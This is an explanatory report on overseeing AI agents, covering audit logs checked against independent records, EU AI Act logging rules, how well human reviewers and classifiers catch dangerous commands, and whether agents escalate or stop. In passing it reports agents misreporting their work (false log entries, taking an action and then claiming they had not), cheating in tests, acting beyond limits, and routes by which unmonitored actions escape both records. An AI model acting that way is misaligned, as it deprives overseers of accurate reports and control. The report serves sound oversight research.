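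Dai and colleagues detected false records by comparing the harness's log with a second record that the harness did not write. They placed software outside the harness to record all of the harness's traffic with the model, the processes it started and the files it changed. Anything only in the outside record was an omission from the harness's log, and anything only in the harness's log was an invention or a change. The comparison exposed all 28 false records. In a stricter test with rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs.

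The tests covered five coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes, so the rates may not carry over to a claims department. Checking an agent's log against a separate record should still work there, because accountants have long checked a company's books against its bank statements in the same way. Many business agents act through systems that already keep separate records. A deployer can compare a refund agent's log with the payment processor's statement, and a renewals agent's log with the mail gateway's records.

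In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's log has a valid signature and lists three external emails, but the gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, its log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. Giving each agent its own account would at least rule out the last explanation.

Most deployers would have to build this comparison themselves. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and three had an append-only log written by the agent's own software. Even with a second record, if an agent reaches a service by a route that neither system monitors, the two records will match even though both are incomplete.

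### What the law requires

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the period of each use and the identity of the people who verified a match. It does not specify whether other high-risk agents must log who approved an email or the details of a tool call.

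Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. A company that uses an agent through a provider's cloud service should therefore settle in its contract who holds which logs and how it can obtain them. Six months may be too short, since a customer could bring a claim years after the agent acted.

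These duties will start with the rest of the high-risk rules. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that even then, Article 12 will not require tamper-evident logs. A provider could comply using a log that its own staff can edit. Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and a European one was awaiting approval.

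An international scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026 produced broader, voluntary consensus guidance on managing agents. One of its ten principles is auditability, which means that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. Under this guidance, the agent's developer should build the logging, the deployer should adapt and protect it, and whoever coordinates several agents should keep their records consistent.

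The consensus also calls for developers to log reasoning traces, including plans that the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their records because its form varies between models and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid storing it. A deployer can check whether an agent followed an approval rule without seeing its reasoning, so recording actions, inputs and approvals should take priority.

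### Cost and private data

Keeping good records adds little computing overhead. The Aegis gate's eight-millisecond check includes signing and chaining its records. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, the full system took about 48 millionths of a second to process a typical record and used 512 bytes to store it, compared with 272 for a plain log. At that size, records of 10,000 actions a day would take up about five megabytes, although complete prompts and attachments would take far more. The second record in Dai and colleagues' strict test took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, mainly because two of the agents rewrote their whole log at every step.

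Anchoring is also cheap if the deployer chooses the right service. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that one anchor for every 100 records costs $2.30 per 100,000 records on a low-cost blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. These figures depend on assumed fees and currency prices. The larger expense is probably staff time, because someone has to connect each system to the log and investigate when two records conflict.

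Privacy is a harder problem, because a complete record copies customers' details, confidential documents and sometimes passwords into one place, where an intruder could steal them all. The best protection is to store less. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second record contain only the fields needed to check the rule. For the Hartwell email, the gateway can keep the attachment's hash instead of the attachment. But a hash can only identify the file, so an auditor would need the file itself to find out whether it contained other customers' prices.

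As a compromise, Bindschaedler and colleagues store the contents separately from the chain and encrypt each record with its own key. A company can then give an auditor the keys to three disputed emails out of 1,000 without exposing the rest. This works when the company cooperates, but if a court orders it to hand over the key for a whole batch, the recipient can derive the key to every record in that batch.

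*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a way to delete personal data without breaking a chain that reveals every deletion. The chain covers a hash of the data instead of the data itself, so the company can erase an old email and the chain will still verify. The software adds the erasure to the chain as a new record. An auditor can later confirm that the agent sent the email and that the software allowed it.

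A deployer can also erase data by destroying its encryption key, but only if nobody can recreate that key. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, deleting a record's key isn't enough, because software can derive it again from a batch key. Deleting the batch key as well isn't enough either, because software can derive that from a master secret. The remaining hash can also reveal erased content such as a phone number, because someone could hash every possible number until one matched. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that their method satisfies the EU's data protection law. They say compliance depends on the jurisdiction, how easily someone could link the remaining data to a person, and the company's retention policy.

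Erasure can also make it impossible to tell whether a rule was broken. Once the company has erased the Hartwell attachment, nobody can check whether it contained another customer's prices. Before a file's deletion date, the company should run any checks that depend on its contents and keep each result with the version of the rule applied.

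## Do human reviewers catch bad actions?

Requiring human approval prevents harm only if the reviewer refuses bad actions. Supporters of approval assume that reviewers usually will, while supporters of automated review believe that most people soon stop checking. An audit record can show that a manager approved an email, but not whether the manager read it first. People did very badly in the largest direct test, which comes from Anthropic.

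### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published the experiment in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, would become the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

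The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The decline looks like approval fatigue, Anthropic's term for people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. But fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers still approved about five in six of the dangerous commands early in a session. Some of this may be automation bias, which can affect even the first request, and some testers may not have recognised the danger. It is unclear how much they knew about such commands, because they are described as professional testers in Anthropic's article but as developers in its chart caption, which the software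 developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either the people or the classifier in the experiment. This matters because a reviewer that refused everything would catch 100 per cent of bad actions. The closest figure comes from Anthropic staff's sessions, where an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions.

### What people added to the classifier

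A deployer might hope to get the best of both by having a person check whatever the classifier allows. Anthropic's counts show how much that would have helped. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
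| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5 per cent. Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, an improvement of about half a percentage point. The classifier would have caught 800 of the 910 commands that people approved.

If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught six, so those commands were probably harder for people to spot too. Six is a small number, though, and these testers also had many routine prompts to review. Someone who received only a few doubtful cases a day might do better.

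A reviewer who misses most wrong actions can still be worth having when the potential loss is large. The earlier estimate of when a gate saves money assumed that reviewers notice 80 per cent of wrong actions. If they notice only 13.6 per cent, one action in 1,000 is wrong and a review costs $2, the gate saves money when the unrecoverable loss exceeds about $14,700. If they notice 5 per cent, the threshold rises to $40,000. Even the tired testers would therefore justify a gate on the $48,000 payment, but not on a $40 refund.

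### What happens in real use

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. Neither figure measures how many bad actions users catch. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected only the dangerous ones would still approve 99.9 per cent of prompts. Users may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different design.

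According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some point turned off approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. If software turns those approvals into a standing permission, it stops asking the user to check later actions.

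Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions also favours auto mode. Anthropic found harm that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so a difference in flagging rates could produce the gap by itself. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, making the two modes equally dangerous. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, matching the published figures. Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode. Users also chose their own mode. A fair comparison would assign modes at random and count harm across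 all sessions.

### Would people with more at stake do better?

Defenders of approval can reply that the testers had no reason to care, because the code was not theirs and they lost nothing by clicking "approve". A finance manager who will have to explain a missing $48,000 has more reason to be careful.

Research on AI advice gives this some support. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine tested online crowd workers who had no stake or expertise in the task. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. Where such experts did show bias, it was much weaker.

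But people reviewing agents' work on real software projects also seem to relax. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public projects. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, and written comments on the code fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general. However, the agents may have improved, which would justify approving more of their code. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, so they can't rule this out.

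The evidence on expertise is mixed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers build small functions with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal, and the programmers knew that those checks covered only the basics. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, although the advanced group had only seven people. The programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was correct, since they rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures.

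*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from technical expertise. The study gave 303 people realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had secretly compromised, for example through a note hidden in a job applicant's résumé. When shown only a standard disclaimer, 6.8 per cent of technical professionals and 9.6 per cent of other users noticed anything odd. Li and colleagues argue that expertise makes people more vulnerable, but the difference is too small to establish that. Participants also had to notice the problem unprompted, which is harder than judging a specific request.

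People who said beforehand that they often checked AI output noticed no more of the attacks than anyone else. This is discouraging for the EU's AI Act, which calls for reviewers to be aware of automation bias. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), it is the only psychological bias the Act names. Awareness probably does little unless the reviewer also has the time and evidence to check.

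### Studies from outside the company

Willison accepts that constant approval does not produce safe behaviour, but notes that the classifier still missed 11 per cent of the commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results, which matters because Anthropic sells the classifier that performed best.

People did much better in the closest independent comparison. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who were asked to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested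 ones and allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary ones.

Yan's results also suggest that automated review does not reliably prevent bad approvals when people still decide the doubtful cases. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and passed only the doubtful ones to a person. It correctly escalated all seven unrequested actions, but people then approved 46 per cent of them.

Some of those approvals were probably not mistakes. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which a traveller might well want without having asked for it. The second group approved 40 per cent of the escalated actions other than the airport call. Yan measured whether people held the agent to its assigned task, not whether they would notice a command that destroys a database.

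Bad requests were also much more common in Yan's study, where they made up seven in 18, than in Anthropic's, where testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. Reviewers who keep finding problems have a reason to keep looking, so a company whose agent is wrong once in 1,000 actions should expect a catch rate closer to Anthropic's than to Yan's, unless its approval requests are much easier to judge.

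### What makes review better

The fall in reviewers' catch rate from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment is the best evidence for asking them to approve fewer actions. But even a fresh reviewer who catches 17 per cent is a poor safeguard. In Yan's study, the group with automated review answered ten prompts instead of 18 but blocked slightly fewer unrequested actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's result. Still, asking less often won't help people who can't tell what they are approving.

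Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also recommends rotation, along with work that preserves reviewers' skills, because people who only supervise gradually lose the ability to step in. These proposals are plausible, but neither paper tests them.

**Whole plans.** The 39 per cent rejection rate shows that people do challenge plans, and involving them early can save time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming an agent's work at intermediate steps cut completion time by 13.5 per cent compared with confirming it only at the end, and 81 per cent preferred the intermediate checks. Faster work isn't necessarily safer, though. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level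 plan can't catch an error in the details of a later tool call.

A sensible plan may even make such errors harder to notice. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of displaying what a web-browsing agent had done. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary that set out the task's requirements. This ranking is tentative because each of the three studies had only 12 people.

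Approval prompts often show a command without its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, such as a request to run a script that didn't show what the script would do.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested better prompts with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about email, documents and purchasing. In one case, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing where the contents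 came from. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of request:

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
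| The same facts, arranged to explain the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information more than halved the unsafe approvals but doubled the time per decision. Most of the gain came from adding facts. The benefit of arranging those facts around the consequence is uncertain, because the adjusted estimate ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Half of the requests were unsafe, so these reviewers had more reason to be suspicious than most employees would.

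A clearer display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that their final display design helped people find an agent's errors faster but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. People who missed an error were also more certain that the agent was right.

Reviewers also need actions to be easy to check. Li and colleagues found that alerts that interrupted users raised the share who noticed an attack from 8.6 to 25 per cent. The share rose from 9.8 to 50 per cent on a web-search task, where people could check the result quickly, but only from 9.3 to 15 per cent on an email task that needed more detailed checking. Refusing an action should be easy too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when the correction took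 extra effort.

**Planted test cases.** A deployer can occasionally insert a fake bad request that can't run, then tell the reviewer whether they caught it. This measures how often the deployer's own reviewers catch bad requests, which can help it decide where gates are worthwhile. Anthropic's experiment essentially ran this test 1,053 times.

Planted cases may also keep people alert, but the evidence for this is less clear. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers fixed 28 per cent of the hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their first-round solutions had really performed. Practice may account for some of the improvement. Obvious failures had a shorter-lived effect. Programmers fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came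 in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people. If alertness really does fade this fast, though, a monthly test would measure reviewers' attention but do little to maintain it.

### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies tested finance staff approving payments at their own company, the setting where defenders of human approval expect people to do well. A useful trial would randomly assign employees who already approve supplier payments to three groups for several months. One group would review every payment, another would review only those that an automated reviewer escalated, and in the third the automated reviewer would decide alone. Every request would show the same evidence and consequences, to keep poor screen design from skewing the results.

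The researchers would plant bad payments among the real ones and stop them before any money moved. Some would imitate fraud, such as a forged change of bank details, and others would imitate honest mistakes, such as paying an invoice twice. Staff would know that tests occurred but not when. The planted cases would have to be rare, since frequent ones would make staff unusually watchful. With 60 employees, 40 payments each per day and one planted case in every 500 payments, three months of work would produce about 290 cases, or just under 100 for each arrangement. That is roughly enough to distinguish a catch rate of 60 per cent from 80 per cent, but not 70 from 75. Large differences between employees would require a bigger trial.

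The trial should also count the legitimate payments that each arrangement refused or delayed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring the quality of people's interventions, their time and mental workload, and whether they recovered from the error.

The researchers should also run the automated reviewer on every payment in the first group, without acting on its verdicts or showing them to staff. They could then make the same table of overlaps as for Anthropic's testers. If, after three months, experienced staff still caught, say, half of the bad payments that the automated reviewer missed, companies would have good reason to keep them reviewing payments. If they caught one in twenty, as the testers did, the money would be better spent on tighter limits and a better automated reviewer.

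## Can agents tell when a decision needs a person?

Anthropic's testers did better before routine prompts tired them, so sending people only the exceptions should help, as long as there is a way to recognise them. A deployer can set fixed triggers, such as requiring a person to see any payment above $1,000. It can also rely on the agent to detect its own uncertainty, or have an outside monitor follow the agent's work.

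Fixed triggers mainly pick out actions that would do serious damage if they were wrong, while the agent's uncertainty is about whether the action is wrong. A monitor can estimate both the potential damage and the chance of error, but only from the facts it receives.

### A rule for when to escalate

On money alone, a deployer should escalate an action when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *r*

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *c* the reviewer's catch rate, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead and *r* the cost of the review. This is the earlier formula for approval gates with different letters, applied to one action at a time instead of a whole category. Something therefore has to estimate *p* for each action.

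Suppose a wrong payment would lose a company $5,000 and a review costs $4. If the reviewer catches 90 per cent of wrong payments, the agent should escalate once the chance of error exceeds about 0.09 per cent. If the reviewer catches only 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold rises to 0.59 per cent. A company with weak reviewers should therefore escalate less and rely more on other controls.

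The rule leaves out several costs. Reviewers sometimes reject correct actions, and Yan's participants rejected 5.9 per cent of the necessary ones. If each wrong rejection costs $50, the average review costs about $3 more, and the threshold rises from 0.09 to 0.15 per cent. Delays can also cause losses, for example when a security fix waits in a queue.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a similar threshold, assuming the reviewer is always right. An agent should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − *r*/*L*, which is 99.92 per cent for the $5,000 payment. They also prove that consistent overconfidence and consistent underconfidence both raise the expected cost. Applying a 99.92 per cent threshold would take far more precision than agents have shown in tests, so a large potential loss should trigger escalation however confident the agent is.

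### What fixed triggers can recognise

Ordinary code can check how large a payment is, whether a message contains health data, or whether a deletion can be undone. The deployer can test these checks in advance.

A trigger on irreversible actions might also produce few requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public interface, and judged 0.8 per cent irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 10,000 calls a day would send people 80 requests. But nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where version control makes many changes easy to undo. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, so the share would be much higher for a customer-service agent. A Claude model classified the calls and could not always distinguish real actions from tests.

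Like spending caps, fixed triggers miss small mistakes such as a $40 refund to the wrong customer. Some rules that look fixed also depend on the agent's judgement. The telecom policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents, permits a transfer to a person only if the request is outside what the agent can do, and the agent has to decide whether it is. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI Knows Its Limits* (2026), by the technology chief of the compliance company Flagright, recommends that agents stop when they cross "confidence, policy or risk thresholds". Code can enforce a policy threshold, but a confidence threshold is only as reliable as the agent's estimate of its own accuracy.

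### How often agents stop to ask

Anthropic also studied when Claude Code stops by itself, using 500,000 interactive sessions. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. Its questions also increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, a turn being the work between one user message and the next stop, these were the most common reasons for stopping:

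| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The fourth is the kind of stop that the PocketOS agent failed to make.

In 32 per cent of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In at least some of the first group, the agent probably should have asked.

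Experienced users gave the agent more freedom than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9 per cent among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, although experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

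The study's greatest weakness is that it cannot show whether the stops came at the right moments. If Claude Code guessed when it should have asked, the study counts the turn as completed. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before working, may have affected the results. The data also cover only one company's products in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed. In addition, software engineers can check an agent's work more easily than most people can.

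### Do agents ask when information is missing?

Experiments can answer this question better, because the researchers know which facts the agent is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five necessary facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks. In one task, an agent must count a racing team's "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague, who answers only questions about a missing fact.

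Most of the gaps appear only once the agent starts work. When the researchers let Claude Opus 4.6 read the database tasks but not explore the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61 to 11 per cent. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

To discourage both silence and constant questions, Trinh and colleagues combine two measures. Recall is the share of hidden facts that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that concern a hidden fact. Their harmonic mean is

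Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80 per cent recall but 8 per cent precision, and scores 14.5 per cent.

In results from April 2026, four leading models solved 86 to 91 per cent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the facts. When they had to ask for the facts, they solved 5 to 39 per cent. None solved more than 10 per cent of the programming tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14 per cent of the missing facts in the database tasks, though over half of its questions were relevant.

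Newer models do much better. In early December, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking included these scores, which appear to be the share of all 300 tasks solved within three attempts:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
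| GPT-5.4 | 9.7% |

The margins of error are about four to six points, so the top three are effectively tied. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 24 per cent in April, so a change in the testing may explain some of the improvement. But the gap between old and new models in the ranking is too large for that to be the main cause.

These scores still overstate how far a deployer can trust an agent to escalate. They do not penalise unnecessary questions, and they allow three attempts, whereas a company paying a supplier gets only one. An agent that asks for missing facts may also still ignore limits. Grok 4.7 ranks near the top here but cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs in Gray Swan's tests.

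Current models ask much less often in a more ordinary setting. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. On tasks that asked for information, where users most often left out requirements, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent. No other model exceeded 5 per cent. The models asked 609 questions in total, of which 24 per cent were about an omitted requirement and 53 per cent were about something the user had already stated.

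The difference between the two tests probably comes from their design. HiL-Bench tells the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and instructs it to ask about anything it cannot resolve. Its tasks are also nearly impossible without the missing facts. But an agent that does not know a user's preference can still produce something that looks finished, and most unclear requests at work are probably like this.

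How often an agent asks for help also depends heavily on the model. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each attempted 100 office tasks with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through the task and Claude asked its first halfway through, which may be too late if the agent has already sent an email.

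Training can improve these habits. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model for asking well about one kind of task and found that it also improved on the other. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask when the answer is likely to be useful. It asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. When the test mixed vague and complete instructions, it decided correctly whether to ask in 83.95 per cent of cases. Other methods with similar asking rates were often less accurate, so a deployer can't judge an agent by how often it asks.

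*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise task completion by about 15 percentage points when the goal is unclear, but would do little to reduce violations of the task's constraints.

### Do agents stop when they should not act?

Sometimes an agent should do nothing until a person has looked. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested whether agents recognize these cases, using 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in only one detail, but the agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other. It gets credit only if it decides correctly on both, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

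The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of the pairs right, with Claude Opus 4.7 effectively tied at 59.4. On average, models acted correctly in 80.6 per cent of the tasks that called for action and held back in 59.1 per cent of those that did not. Stronger models have since appeared, so these scores probably understate what agents can now do. But better task performance may not be enough to make agents stop when they should, because a model that solved the first task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop on the second.

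Models were no more cautious when a task could alter records or send messages. They correctly held back in 58.5 per cent of these tasks, and in 61.8 per cent of tasks that only required a report. Under the decision rule, they should be much more cautious in the first group, where *L* is usually larger.

Often the agent had the necessary information and went ahead anyway. Among problems that appeared only during the work, 74 per cent of the failures to stop came after a tool had returned the warning sign. In one case, the agent had contradictory instructions for cancelling and rebooking a flight, and seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In 2.6 per cent of all runs where the agent should have stopped, it took the action and then claimed it had not. A deployer that counted only the agent's messages would record these runs as successful escalations.

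### Does an agent's confidence match its accuracy?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, none of them among today's strongest, on recorded decisions such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each model predicted the decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. It also received a hint about how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

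GPT-5-mini tended to act rather than escalate once its chance of being right reached 53 per cent, while the threshold for GPT-5-nano, from the same family, was 91 per cent. Two other models would still escalate more than half the time even if the hint implied they were certain to be right. Switching models can therefore change how many decisions reach a company's staff.

Without the hint, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66 per cent of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimate was close on average, at 80 per cent against an actual 78, but it was far too doubtful about some loans and far too confident about some offensive comments.

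Telling a model that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation helped mainly when the model also had room to reason. With both, GPT-5-mini's share of correct escalation decisions rose from 64.7 to 87.1 per cent. Another model, trained on worked examples of the calculation, made almost no mistakes. But when the researchers removed the hint about its accuracy, it made up a figure, which lowered its score to about 84 per cent. It had learned to use an error rate it was given but not to estimate its own. A deployer could supply a real rate from its audit records, such as how often the agent's refunds of a particular kind had turned out to be wrong.

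*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that, for agents that hand work to a stronger model, matching confidence to actual accuracy matters more than improving the system that routes the work. It also concludes that the most damaging errors are those the agent makes confidently, which its own uncertainty cannot catch.

### Handing customers to a person

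Customer-service tests include cases in which the agent should transfer the customer to a person. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) ran eight such cases four times each on five models. When the simulated customers were cooperative, the models succeeded in 56 to 94 per cent of runs. GPT-4.1-mini had the highest success rate, and its rate was also 94 per cent when the customers were impatient.

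But impatience also led the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, to make many more transfers on a wider set of tasks. In 240 runs, it transferred 17 cooperative customers and 87 impatient ones, which Shim and colleagues considered excessive. The agent seems to have responded more to the customer's mood than to whether it could solve the problem. These are 2025 models and eight cases are very few, but the result illustrates why a high success rate on necessary transfers is not enough to show that an agent can tell when a decision needs a person.

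A deployer can reduce such transfers by combining the agent's judgement with fixed rules. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which a model flags possible transfers and ordinary code determines whether to make them. The code uses a running count of earlier clarifications and requests for a person, and one angry message is not enough to trigger a transfer.

Handover can work well in a narrow setting. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers in a regulated business and routes them to the right team. More than 90 per cent of its handovers were correct, and it made more than 90 per cent of the handovers it should have made. Deciding when to hand over is easier for an agent that mostly sorts cases than for one that must also try to solve them.

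Scoring handovers is difficult too. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 500 scenarios based on real support calls, and counted an appropriate transfer as a success. Simple rules could check whether the agent had used the required tools, but not whether a transfer was appropriate. GPT-5.4 passed the rules in 90.6 per cent of scenarios, while five AI judges passed it in 33.8 to 58.6 per cent, depending on the judge. Across all the models, the judges' agreement was only moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *MM-tau-p²* (2026), an agent correctly diagnosed a locked SIM card and transferred the customer because it could not unlock the card itself. One judge counted this as a success and another as a failure.

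### What an outside monitor can catch

A monitor does not depend on the agent to notice its own mistake. The online retailer Alibaba used one in a field experiment in August 2024, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed. An agent handled standard customer problems while an algorithm watched for trouble and passed risky chats to a human supervisor. Supervisors could also step in earlier. The researchers compared 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that people had handled from the start:

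| Reason for escalation | Share of chats | Change in chat length | Change in rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor found a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change |
| Monitor found a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 |

The monitor worked well for technical problems, which it usually found early, but it tended to recognise frustration late in the chat, after the damage had built up. Supervisors then sent fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution, and customers were 6 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem within a week.

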